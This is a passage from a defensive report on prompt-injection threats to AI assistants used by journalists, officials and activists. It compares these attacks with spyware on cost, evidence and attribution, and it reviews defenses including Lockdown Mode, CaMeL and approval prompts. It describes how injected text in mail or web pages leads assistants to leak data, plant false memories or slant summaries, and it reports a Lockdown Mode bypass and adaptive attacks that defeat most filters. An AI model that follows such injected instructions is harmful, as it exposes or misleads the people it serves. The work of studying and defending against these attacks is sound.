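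| Chat history | The user's questions and the assistant's answers | The user and the AI company | The answer may look normal |
| Assistant memory | A false fact or planted instruction | The user and the AI company | The entry may be plausible and have no clear origin |
| Connector logs | Which service the assistant opened, and when | Usually an administrator; private users may see little | Hostile access can look like ordinary use |
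| AI company's records | The text the model received and the actions it took | The company, and authorities with legal power to demand it | The company may not keep the records for long |

Chat history is the easiest of these to check, but it can be misleading. After the memory attack that Varonis tested on Copilot, a user who reread the conversation would have found nothing odd. The injected text may never appear in the chat, because the connector passes it to the model without displaying it.

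A connector log showing that the assistant opened ten emails on Tuesday may look the same whether the user or an attacker caused this. An investigator would need to compare the log with what the user had asked for at the time. That is possible for a newsroom whose administrator keeps detailed records, but a freelancer with a personal account may have no such records.

A hostile message is in some ways better evidence than the traces spyware leaves, because it is text and may stay in the mailbox for years unless someone deletes it. With the owner's consent, an investigator could search old mail much as the two web studies searched Common Crawl, first looking for familiar phrases and then having a person review the matches. This would take little effort, but it would miss carefully tailored messages. A hostile web page is harder to recover because its owner can change it after the assistant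 visits.

Finding the message would establish that someone was targeted. Proving that the attack succeeded would require a record showing that the assistant read the message and then did something the user had not requested. Spyware often leaves that kind of proof on the phone, but for assistants the AI company is likely to have the best evidence.

Running the message through the assistant again would not settle the question, because results vary from run to run and the company may have replaced the model since the attack.

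Attribution could be harder as well. Analysts can often trace spyware to its seller, but anyone can write a paragraph of instructions, and a government's may look much like a criminal's. Investigators would have to rely on the account that sent the message, the server that received the stolen data and the choice of target. One advantage over spyware cases is that the AI company holding the records is not a suspect, whereas the fullest logs of a Pegasus attack belong to the agency that may have carried it out. The company may still be reluctant to publicize a failure of its own product.

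### Whether anyone would warn the target

Many of the attacks on phones became public because Apple, WhatsApp or Google warned the target. Google and Microsoft run both email services and assistants, so they could in principle connect a hostile message to what the assistant did next. A company that offers only an assistant sees the email when a connector fetches it and may know less about the sender.

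It is unclear whether AI companies notify people who are attacked through an assistant. Google warns account holders about government-backed attackers, as it did for members of the World Uyghur Congress, but this doesn't show that it would warn them if Gemini read a suspicious instruction. Anthropic reports that it investigated people who misused Claude to attack others and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but the targets may not hear about it.

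An AI company could reach the victim of an injection more easily, since the victim is its own customer, but deciding when to send a warning would be difficult. Many injections are pranks or attempts to keep AI systems off a website, and a company that reported all of them would teach its users to ignore the notices. People take Apple's warnings seriously because they are rare. To send a comparable warning, an AI company would have to recognize the injection and have reason to think that a capable attacker had targeted that particular user.

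In the real cases so far, Google found the hostile text by searching an archive, Barracuda by analyzing an email and ESET by examining malware. None of these discoveries began with an AI company telling a user that their assistant had behaved strangely, so the absence of such a warning should give an at-risk user little comfort.

### How much the missing cases prove

A lack of public cases is stronger evidence that attacks are rare when attacks are more likely to become public. If attackers have targeted *k* people through their assistants, and each case independently has a probability *q* of being discovered and published, the chance that no case is public is (1 − *q*)^*k*.

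If one case in ten became public, fifty victims would produce at least one public case more than 99 percent of the time, so the current lack of public cases would be strong evidence against an attack on that scale. If only one in a hundred became public, there would be a 60 percent chance that none of the fifty cases would become public. It would take about 300 victims to bring that chance down to 5 percent.

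Nobody knows *q*, but it is probably low for assistants. Users may see nothing unusual and never receive a warning, and private accounts may offer few logs. The cases are also not independent, because once investigators understand one attack, they can look for others like it, as Citizen Lab did with its fingerprint for Graphite servers. Before the first discovery, they have less to search for, so a long period with no known cases could end with several found at once.

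Attacks can also take years to become public. More than three and a half years passed between the first infection of Stelios Kouloglou's phone and Citizen Lab's report on it. With a similar delay, an attack on an AI assistant in late 2025 would not become public until 2029.

Security companies have a strong incentive to announce the first confirmed victim, and they have looked hard enough to find crude injections in web pages and a decoy in a Ukrainian malware sample. If governments were attacking assistants on a large scale, someone would probably have noticed. But a careful attacker who had tried it on a few dozen people could easily have escaped notice.

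## Judging what carries over from spyware to assistants

Governments' past choices are a better guide to what they will do next than the lack of a confirmed victim, which is weak evidence. They chose spyware and phishing for practical reasons, such as what data each method collects, how long its access lasts and how much it costs. The more of these advantages an attack on an assistant shares, the more likely the same attackers are to adopt it.

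The table covers nine features of spyware and phishing campaigns. Each grade describes the evidence that the feature also applies to attacks on assistants.

| Feature | What carries over | What does not | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the target | Knowledge of a person's work and contacts helps with any lure | The attacker also has to learn which assistant the person uses | Inferred | An injection written around one person's work, found in their mail |
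| Impersonation | A familiar name or official address makes a message look routine | An assistant may repeat a false message in its own words, which adds to its authority | Observed, as an attempt | Nothing would lower it; a confirmed victim would show that it works |
| Delivery without a click | A message can arrive and do harm without the user opening it | The assistant has to run, usually because the user asks it something | Demonstrated | A real message that took data from someone's assistant |
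| Persistence | A planted memory outlasts a restart or a new phone | The entry collects nothing while the assistant is idle | Demonstrated | A hostile memory found in an at-risk user's account and traced to outside content |
| Breadth of data | Mail, files and calendar | Continuous access to the microphone, camera and encrypted chats | Demonstrated, for parts of an account | A real case of collection across several connected services |
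| Concealment | The user may see nothing unusual | The hostile text may stay in the mailbox, and the AI company may have records | Demonstrated | Company records of a real attack that the user missed |
| Reliability | Attackers can try more than once | The same message can work on one run and fail on the next | Demonstrated for single tasks, inferred for long operations | Evidence of a real operation that kept working for weeks |
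| Cost | The attacker still pays for research and a lure | The attacker needs no phone exploit | Inferred | A contract, price list or court record |
| Exposure to discovery | Companies and researchers can expose a campaign | The phone holds less evidence, and the AI company holds more | Inferred | A forensic report or company warning about an attack on an assistant |

Only impersonation is graded "observed", and the evidence for it is weak. It consists of the phishing email that Barracuda found, which no assistant is known to have obeyed.

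### Where the comparison holds

Research and impersonation carry over most easily, because an attacker can do much of this work before choosing a method. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an attacker who used a language model to find the make and model of a high-value target's computer and asked for photos of the target using the computer. Such research often comes before an attack tailored to the equipment. Finding out which assistant someone uses is a similar task, though no published case shows an attacker doing it.

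According to SecurityWeek, buyers usually pay the most for remote attacks that need nothing from the target. Apple offers researchers up to $2 million for a zero-click attack on an iPhone and $1 million for one that needs a click. Attacks on assistants fall between zero-click and one-click attacks, since they usually need only an ordinary request from the user.

In Intellexa's 2021 sales proposal for its spyware, *Predator Premium National System*, keeping Predator on a phone through a restart appears to cost €2.4 million extra, and a factory reset would still remove it. The false memory that Varonis planted in Copilot survived a password change at no extra cost. Unlike Predator, though, a false memory does not collect data continuously.

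Spyware attacks sometimes fail too. According to CyberInsider, leaked training videos show Intellexa staff looking at failed infection attempts on a customer's live system in Kazakhstan. The company's proposal lists the phones and software versions Predator supports, so a customer has some idea in advance of where it should work. Attackers have less information for predicting whether a prompt injection will work on an assistant.

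OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold is a sensible way to screen reports, but it excludes less reliable attacks that could still endanger an at-risk user.

### What it costs to attack one person

Spyware companies rarely publish prices, but some have come out through leaks and trials. Besides the 2021 proposal, SecurityWeek reported on a later leaked offer from Intellexa. The Jerusalem Post reported testimony about a "standard price" in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO. Calcalist's *Meta defeats NSO in spyware case, wins $168M over WhatsApp hack* gives NSO's revenue from a single WhatsApp flaw.

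The best figure for email comes from a US indictment of two Chinese officials and staff at i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* summarizes the charges, which no court has tested because the defendants remain at large.

| Seller | What the customer got | Price | Rough cost per target |
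|---|---|---|---|
| Intellexa, 2021 proposal | 20 phones at a time, 400 infections in all | €13.6 million | €34,000 per infection |
| Intellexa, later offer | 10 phones at a time, 100 infections in all | About $8 million | $80,000 per infection |
| NSO, standard price | 15 phones at a time | $7 million | Depends on how often the customer changes targets |
| NSO, one WhatsApp flaw | 1,223 people targeted | $61 million in revenue | $50,000 per person |
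| i-Soon, alleged | One hacked email inbox | $10,000 to $75,000 | The same |

The figures in the last column come from division and assume that customers used everything they bought. An agency that used only half of its infections would have paid twice as much for each one it used, and one that had to reinfect a phone would use two on the same person. Still, the results are surprisingly close. Spyware costs millions to buy, but a customer who spreads that cost over many people pays tens of thousands per target.

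Additional targets can cost even less. Intellexa's proposal appears to offer another 100 infections for €900,000, or €9,000 each, so a government that already owns the system would save little by switching to a cheaper method.

No comparable price for an attack on an assistant is public. The i-Soon figure is the most useful substitute because it is what a government allegedly paid for one person's mail. Prompt injection usually exposes only part of a mailbox, so it should be worth less to the same buyer.

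If an attempt costs *c* and works with probability *p*, the average cost per success is *c*/*p*. As an illustration, if researching a target and preparing a message costs $500, a 5 percent success rate means each success costs $10,000, the bottom of i-Soon's range. At 0.5 percent, each success costs $100,000, more than i-Soon charged for a whole inbox. A defense that lowers the success rate can therefore make an attack uneconomic without stopping every attempt.

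### The case that attackers will turn to assistants

A connected assistant can bring together mail, files and plans that an attacker would otherwise have to collect separately, and strangers can often send it content. The assistant can also search that material, and attackers seem willing to pay for that kind of work. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that i-Soon charged extra to analyze the data it stole.

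An injection also avoids the most expensive part of a phone attack, the exploit, which breaks in through a software flaw. Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered up to $3 million for a full attack on a phone in 2019. By 2024 it offered up to $9 million for one that arrived by text message and needed no click, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. More recently, ForkLog reported Crowdfense's top offers as $7 million for iPhones and $5 million for Android. These are maximum offers, which may differ from what Crowdfense actually pays.

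Rewards for flaws in AI products are far smaller. Google pays up to $20,000 for the most serious (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), and bonuses can raise this to $30,000 (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*). Apple's top award before bonuses is 100 times Google's. The gap may mean that flaws in assistants take much less work to find, or that Google considers them less harmful. A bounty shows what a company will pay to fix a flaw, and a government might pay a very different amount to exploit it.

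Losing an exploit is also expensive. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* explains that an exploit is "burned" once a company discovers and patches the flaw, because it no longer works on updated devices. Google has linked Intellexa to at least 15 previously unknown flaws since 2021. An attacker whose prompt injection is discovered may lose only the work that went into it.

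Spyware can also cost more when the target is abroad. Intellexa's 2021 price covered only local phone numbers inside the customer's country, and adding international numbers appears to have cost another €3.5 million, about a quarter of the base price. NSO charged $1 million to $2 million more for foreign phones. An email costs no more to send abroad, which could appeal to a government pursuing exiles.

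Finally, a government that buys spyware has to trust the seller. Amnesty International found that when Intellexa made the leaked training videos, it could still remotely access customers' Predator systems, even those on the customers' own premises. An agency that writes its own injections does not have to reveal its targets to a vendor.

### The case that they will keep their current methods

The attackers documented in forensic investigations already have methods that work. A stolen password or a linked device can give them continuing access to someone's messages, whereas an injection has to succeed again each time the attacker wants something new. Phishing is also cheap, so injection would save much money only for attackers who would otherwise have bought a phone exploit.

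Spyware on a phone can also expose the assistant. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, says Pegasus can take information from "any app installed on the device" (SpaceWar, 2025), which presumably includes an assistant's app and its conversations. Phone spyware may therefore become more valuable as people put more of their work into assistants, and an attacker interested in someone's assistant might still choose to infect the phone.

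The company that runs the assistant is another obstacle for attackers. Intellexa's customers accepted the risk that their own supplier could look into their systems. With an assistant, the target's provider can see the attack and has reason to stop it. Google says it can use what it learns about misuse to change its models and the filters around them. A change on the company's servers also protects people who never install updates.

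This advantage depends on how quickly the company acts, and Microsoft took months to patch the Copilot memory flaw. A fix also may not discourage the attacker for long. Meta argued in court that NSO kept breaking into WhatsApp even as Meta patched the app's flaws, according to The Record's *Jury orders NSO Group to pay $168 million to WhatsApp*.

Conventional exploits may also be getting cheaper. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW built an attack on Google's Chrome browser that could run code on a Windows computer when the user loaded a web page. Building the attack took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges, after months of earlier work. One of the researchers said a team of four would previously have needed six to nine months. Google paid $250,000 for the report and has fixed the flaws.

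AI may also shorten an exploit's useful life. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled in 2026. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) argues that buyers must now assume an exploit for heavily studied software will expire sooner, because AI is searching the same code. A spyware company might pay less for each exploit but need to replace it more often. Apple also says its newest protections make iPhone attacks much more expensive to develop, and XBOW's result on Windows does not show otherwise. Nobody can yet say whether the total cost of phone spyware will rise or fall.

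Sales listings offer a little evidence about demand. The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied advertisements for exploits on underground markets from January to October 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, Microsoft products accounted for 32 percent, and one seller claimed they could take over a Google account after a single click. Antipov doesn't name any AI assistants among the products, but his list is incomplete, and governments buy much of what they use privately. Attackers may also have little reason to buy an injection from an underground seller, since it is only text.

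### Which attackers have the most to gain

A government that already has working spyware has even less reason to switch to prompt injection. It has paid for the system, each additional phone costs relatively little, and an infected phone provides more than an assistant can. It might still use prompt injection against someone whose phone it could not infect.

Contractors have better reasons to experiment. According to the indictment, i-Soon charged for each inbox it hacked, and sometimes broke in on its own initiative before looking for a buyer. Such a company pays for its failed attempts, but it can also keep whatever it saves by using a cheaper method. Security services that cannot afford spyware, or cannot find a company willing to sell it, also have reason to experiment. They may still prefer phishing, which gives them the whole account.

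Legal pressure on spyware companies could push some customers toward other methods, though the financial penalties so far have been modest. A US judge cut the award against NSO from $168 million to $4 million (Chapman, 2025, *US court bars NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp*), less than the standard price of one Pegasus system. The judge also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users, which could hurt its business more. A Greek court convicted four executives over Predator, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian (ICIJ, *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*). Criminal convictions may deter people in the industry more than fines that a company can treat as a business expense.

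Prompt injection is therefore more likely to be used alongside spyware and phishing than to replace them. This is an inference from prices and incentives, and a single leaked contract for attacks on assistants would be stronger evidence.

### Misleading the user without stealing anything

These comparisons focus mainly on stealing data through an assistant. An attacker could also do harm by changing what the assistant tells its user, because people rely on assistants to learn what their mail and documents contain. A summary might omit a message, make a minor point seem urgent, attribute a statement to the wrong person or describe a real threat as harmless.

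Suppose a reporter asks an assistant to summarize 60 unread emails, and the summary leaves out a source's warning that a document is forged. The reporter may publish a false story even though no private data has left the mailbox. An official who asks for a briefing on a proposed law might read, falsely, that an important critic has dropped their objections. In both cases the correct information is still available, but the user has little reason to look for it.

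Blocking the routes an assistant could use to send data out would not prevent this harm, and investigators would have no stolen data to trace. Assistants sometimes leave things out or get them wrong without any attacker, so a user who noticed the problem might reasonably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

Public propaganda is easier to challenge than a manipulated summary. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes videos from the pro-Russia campaign Operation Overload that appear to use AI voice cloning to impersonate real journalists. Anyone, including the impersonated journalist, can see such a video and say that it is false. A manipulated summary may have only one reader, so nobody else can correct it. It could still affect many people if that reader writes a news story or makes policy.

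Attackers have tried some of these methods, as in Barracuda's phishing email, and researchers have demonstrated others, including the Copilot memory that played down a security flaw. It is still an inference that attackers use them to change what a particular reporter publishes or an official decides.

Planting a false answer in an assistant's summary is unlikely to work consistently. The attacker may not know what the user will ask, and other messages may contradict the false answer. Reporters and officials also have colleagues, editors and documents that can expose a mistake. The attacker may never find out whether the summary influenced a decision, whereas someone who steals data can check what they took. An intelligence service that wants information will usually prefer theft, but a government that only wants to delay an investigation or discredit a source might accept a less certain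 method.

Judging by its rewards, Google appears to consider manipulation less serious than data exposure. According to Particle News, it pays up to $15,000 for flaws that expose sensitive data but at most $5,000 for "context manipulation", which means tampering with the information an assistant works from. That ranking may be reasonable for Google's users as a whole, since a misleading summary of a shopping list does little damage. It is less suitable for officials, particularly those who read only a summary of the documents before a meeting.

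## Limiting what the assistant can reach and do

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only if the assistant has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send data out. Some protections remove one of these conditions. Others leave all three in place and try to make the model less likely to obey a stranger's text. Removing a condition helps at-risk users more, because an attacker cannot restore it by sending more messages.

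| Protection | Effect on the three conditions | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a mailbox or file store | Removes that private data, and the strangers' content in it | Summaries and searches of that account |
| Limiting an automatic task to known senders | Keeps most strangers' content out of that task | Automatic help with new contacts |
| Reading stored copies of web pages | Closes one way out | Up-to-date pages |
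| Stopping connectors from sending or changing anything | Closes another way out | Help with sending, filing and scheduling |
| Asking the user to approve each action | Keeps the way out, but puts a person in front of it | Time and attention |
| Training the model and filtering its input | Leaves all three in place but lowers the chance that an injection works | Little, apart from false alarms |

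A reporter can hardly refuse mail from strangers, and an assistant cannot help with a mailbox without access to private data. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, considers the assistant's ability to send data out by far the easiest condition to restrict without making the assistant much less useful.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that blocks many of the routes by which data could leave ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on February 13 for organizations using the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions. On June 4 the company began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

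In February, OpenAI described the intended users as a small, highly security-conscious group, "such as executives or security teams at prominent organizations". It did not mention journalists or activists, and said most people would not need the setting. In June its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described a wider group: people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. That description fits most at-risk users.

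OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that ordinary software applies them the same way every time. Willison likes this approach because it doesn't rely on an AI model, which an injection could manipulate, to decide whether a request may go out. He also points out that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

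Lockdown Mode, for example, limits ChatGPT's web browsing to copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. Opening a live page sends a request to an outside server, and a hostile instruction could make ChatGPT include private information in that request. A request for a stored copy stays within OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing even if ChatGPT follows the instruction.

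OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the company's current help article, lists the other changes.

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only; search results may be old or missing |
| Images | May not appear in ordinary answers; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep Research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user | Off |
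| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Code cannot use the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot fetch files to analyze; the user can still upload them |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps on accounts an organization manages | The administrator decides |
| Memory, uploaded files and shared conversations | No change |
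| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | No change |

When the setting reached personal accounts in June, connectors that used synced data still worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. Synced data is a copy that ChatGPT can search without contacting the original service each time. The copy can include private information and strangers' messages, so the protection depends on blocking the routes by which data could leave ChatGPT.

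Lockdown Mode does not switch off every app on accounts that an organization manages. A freelancer who turns it on may therefore get stricter limits than a staff reporter whose newsroom has approved many apps. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow apps they don't trust, or actions that make changes an attacker might see. For example, a comment on a document that outsiders can open could reveal as much as an email. Using a trusted app only to read data is less risky because it changes nothing, but it gives the assistant more private data that an attacker could steal by another route.

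In Lockdown Mode, an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's answer, so a reporter who uploads a leaked document could get a false summary. The user has to turn off memory separately, and OpenAI's guide does not suggest that Lockdown Mode removes entries ChatGPT has already saved.

Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat. A reporter could keep it on while working with source material and turn it off to research breaking news, which makes the lost functions easier to accept. But an attacker can try to talk a user into turning it off. That takes the user less effort than creating app-specific passwords, which Keir Giles's attacker talked him into doing.

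### A test that got past it

The security company Check Point found that data could still leave a ChatGPT conversation when Lockdown Mode was on. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that in ChatGPT's desktop app, the theft needed no action from the user. The hostile content could come from a prompt, a shared chat or a customized version of ChatGPT. An attacker could also have used the flaw to show the user a fake ChatGPT update and lead them to malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026.

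The flaw was in how the app displayed certain content, so training the model to resist injections better would not have removed it. Check Point had already found another unforeseen way for messages and uploaded files to leave ChatGPT. OpenAI closed that route on February 20, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

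One company found two such flaws within a year, which suggests that there are more. OpenAI warns that data may still leave through allowed apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. Lockdown Mode still makes theft harder, because the usual routes no longer work and an attacker has to find a flaw in the restrictions. Check Point's result does not show how many other attacks the setting would have stopped.

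### Protections in other assistants

In 2025, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic each described using several layers of defense against prompt injection. None of their descriptions centered on a single setting like Lockdown Mode.

In December 2025 Google described how it protects the version of Gemini that can act inside the Chrome browser. A separate model compares each proposed action with what the user asked for, without seeing the web page's text, so a hostile page is less likely to influence the check. Chrome also limits which sites the assistant can read from and act on during a task, and asks the user before steps such as a purchase.

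Microsoft described methods for marking outside text as untrusted, a filter that looks for injections, and fixed blocks on some known ways to send data out. The fixed blocks matter most for preventing data theft, since the EchoLeak email had got past several of Copilot's other safeguards. The Chrome extension for Claude that Anthropic announced in August 2025 let users choose which sites Claude could access and had Claude ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data.

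Users can get part of Lockdown Mode's effect by disconnecting accounts, turning off web access where the product allows it and not giving advance approval for actions. They have to find each control themselves and check again when the company adds a feature. OpenAI makes some of this easier in its own products by labeling certain features that use the network "Elevated Risk". It says it will remove a label once it considers the risk low enough for general use, which may be too early for someone a government is targeting.

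### Lockdown modes for phones

Apple's Lockdown Mode, which predates OpenAI's setting of the same name, protects the device from spyware. Google's nearest equivalent is Advanced Protection for Android. Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* and Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* list what each one does.

| Area | Apple's Lockdown Mode | Android's Advanced Protection |
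|---|---|---|
| Messages and calls | Blocks most kinds of attachment, links and link previews, and FaceTime calls from anyone the user has not recently called | Warns about links from unknown senders and looks for spam and scams |
| Web | Blocks some complex web technologies | Turns off some Chrome features that attackers could exploit |
| Networks | Does not join insecure Wi-Fi automatically; turns off 2G | Turns off 2G on supported phones |
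| Physical access | The owner must unlock the phone before connecting it to a computer | New USB connections only charge a locked phone, on some models; a phone left locked for 72 hours restarts |
| Apps and settings | Blocks new configuration profiles, which can change how a device works | Blocks apps from unknown sources and limits which apps can read and control the screen |
| Evidence after an attack | None listed | An optional log of security and network events |
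| Limits on what an AI assistant may read or do | None listed | None listed |

Many of these limits correspond to attack methods found in forensic investigations. Apple blocks invitations to manage a home from people the user has not previously invited, and attackers tried to get into two Serbian phones through Apple's smart-home software. The USB limits address the kind of access Russian officers had to Andrey Pivovarov's iPhone. Android's automatic restart could remove spyware that runs only in working memory, and it makes the phone's data unreadable until the owner unlocks the phone.

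The Android log could also help investigators, who have struggled with incomplete records on Android phones. Lee (2026), in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*, says the phone encrypts the log and stores it online for 12 months, and only the user can open it. This should make it harder for an attacker on the phone to erase the evidence. The user has to turn logging on separately. Lee names elected officials, journalists and public figures as targets of the attacks Advanced Protection is meant to stop.

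Neither phone setting would stop an injection in an email that an assistant reads on a company's servers. Google's list of protections includes only one AI assistant, which screens incoming phone calls. A reporter could turn on Apple's Lockdown Mode and still have ChatGPT connected to Gmail with every action approved in advance. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, in turn, would not stop Pegasus from reading the screen. Because Apple and OpenAI use the same name, some people may wrongly assume that turning on one also turns on the other.

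Even on the device, the protection has limits. On November 3, 2026, the research team Calif posted a video that it said showed an exploit running on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. Anoni.net's *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports that by November 8 Calif had given no technical details and Apple had not responded. The video alone doesn't show whether an attacker could use the exploit against a real target. The article also describes a separate campaign, reported by the security company Sekoia, in which attackers planted exploits on websites their targets were likely to visit. Every flaw they used already had a patch, so up-to-date phones were safe from these exploits.

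EFF recommends that at-risk people consider Android's Advanced Protection and thinks it improves security without drastically changing daily use. But it blocks the installation of apps from outside official stores and, Google notes, updates to such apps already on the phone. An activist who depends on an app that a government has forced out of the store could be left with an outdated version. Some automation and customization apps also lose functions, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*. A phone may also have no signal where only 2G is available.

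Google's account protection is a separate step from its device protection. EFF notes that enrolling an account requires a passkey or a security key, a small device used to sign in. Enrollment also prevents the user from creating app-specific passwords, so it would have blocked the method used against Giles on a Google account.

### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

Developers also try to make the model itself resist injections by training it on examples and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. In December 2025 OpenAI described a model it had trained to search for injections that worked on its Atlas browser. The company then trained Atlas against the attacks this model found. A content filter is usually a second, smaller model that examines text before the assistant reads it and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection.

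Both methods work best against familiar attacks. A capable attacker can study what a defense blocks and try something else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking, including trained models, filters and ways of marking untrusted text. For most of them, the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated searches and human testers, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The original tests had mainly shown that the defenses stopped attacks that weren't designed to get around them.

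These attackers could make many attempts, measure how close each one came and, in some tests, look inside the model, which a government could not always do. Someone attacking a commercial assistant might see only whether stolen data arrived. But they can practice on their own account with the same assistant before writing to the target. The 90 percent figure therefore overstates the chance that one real email would succeed, while a rate measured with old attacks probably understates the risk to an at-risk user.

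The best commercial models have become better at resisting prompt injection. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that injections against its browser extension succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without its new protections and 11.2 percent with them. By November the rate was about 1 percent for a newer model facing an adaptive attacker in a different browser test. Anthropic said that even 1 percent was a meaningful risk. Because the tests differed, the drop from 11.2 to 1 percent doesn't measure the improvement exactly.

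### Approval by the user

An assistant can ask its user before it sends a message, shares a file or buys something. This could stop many thefts, because few people would knowingly approve sending their tax documents to a stranger.

How well an approval request protects the user depends on what it shows. Users can check a message if they see its recipient and full text, but they learn very little from a request to approve "the next step". Ordinary software, rather than the model, should produce the display, because a model that has obeyed an injection may describe its action misleadingly. SafeBreach's notification attack on Gemini worked partly because the user never heard what they were approving.

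Someone who sees 40 approval requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, will probably stop reading them carefully. If the assistant asked only before sending data out or taking an action the user cannot undo, there would be few enough requests for each to get some attention. However, an attacker may then be able to do harm through an action the designers thought too minor to require approval.

Requiring approval does not protect the user from false information. The user can check where an email is going but may have no way to tell that the assistant left an important message out of a summary. A user who believes a false answer may also approve a harmful action because of it.

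### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach assumes that the model will sometimes follow an injected instruction, and designs the software so that an attacker gains little when it does. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built such a system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a reporter asks an assistant to find an editor's latest email and send the file it mentions to a colleague.

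1. One model reads only the reporter's request. It writes a short program with three steps: find the email, get the name of the file and send that file to the colleague.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the name of the file. It has no power to send anything or open another service.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before the file goes out, the software applies a rule, for example that a file may go only to people who already have permission to read it.

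An instruction in the email cannot add a step to forward the rest of the mailbox, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. The instruction could still make the second model return the wrong file name. The rule in the fourth step limits the damage, because the software won't send a file that the colleague has no permission to see.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for assistants, while keeping its security guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. This seven-point loss is modest for someone whose mailbox contains the names of sources, though users of a commercial product might be less willing to accept it.

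The guarantee depends on how well the rules are written. Rules that are too loose let data out, while rules that are too strict block useful work or send the user constant requests for approval. Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. If the reporter says "do whatever my editor asks in this email", the assistant cannot know the steps until it has read the message. Most importantly for journalists and officials, CaMeL controls actions but cannot prevent the second model from returning a false summary of a document, or detect when it does.

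### Why a low success rate can mislead

Companies usually report how often a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If *n* attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that one attempt works | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
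| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defense stops 99 percent of injections, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will more likely than not get at least one through. Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1 percent lowers that chance to about 10 percent, but the attacker can bring it back up by sending ten times as many messages. The attempts can also be spread across people, so an attacker who wants one newsroom's documents could send two messages to each of 50 employees.

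These figures can overstate the risk because real attempts are not independent. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent success rate because it always works on one assistant in 100 and never works on the others. Sending it 100 times to the same person would still give the attacker only a 1 percent chance of success.

Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model it has since replaced, on a test from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some of the test's scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

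Detection lowers an attacker's chance of eventual success because it can end the series of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and after each failure there is a probability *d* that someone notices and stops the attacker for good. An attacker who would otherwise keep trying forever then succeeds with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). If *p* is 1 percent, that probability falls from certainty to about 9 percent when defenders notice one failure in ten, and to about 50 percent when they notice only one in 100.

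Blocking a single email address would not stop the attacker, who can open another account, and a user who never learns that an injection failed would not know to block the sender. The AI company has a better chance of stopping the attacker because it may see similar hostile text in several users' accounts and can change the assistant for all of them at once. Users can still reduce the number of attempts that could succeed by keeping strangers' mail out of tasks that run automatically.

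Unlike making the model more resistant, blocking a route for sending data out can stop every attempt to use that route, even if the model obeys every injected instruction. This requires a restriction without flaws. If it has one like the flaw Check Point found, the first attempt may succeed. The risk then depends less on how many times attackers try than on whether they find a flaw before the company does.

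## Three worked threat models and the help each person needs

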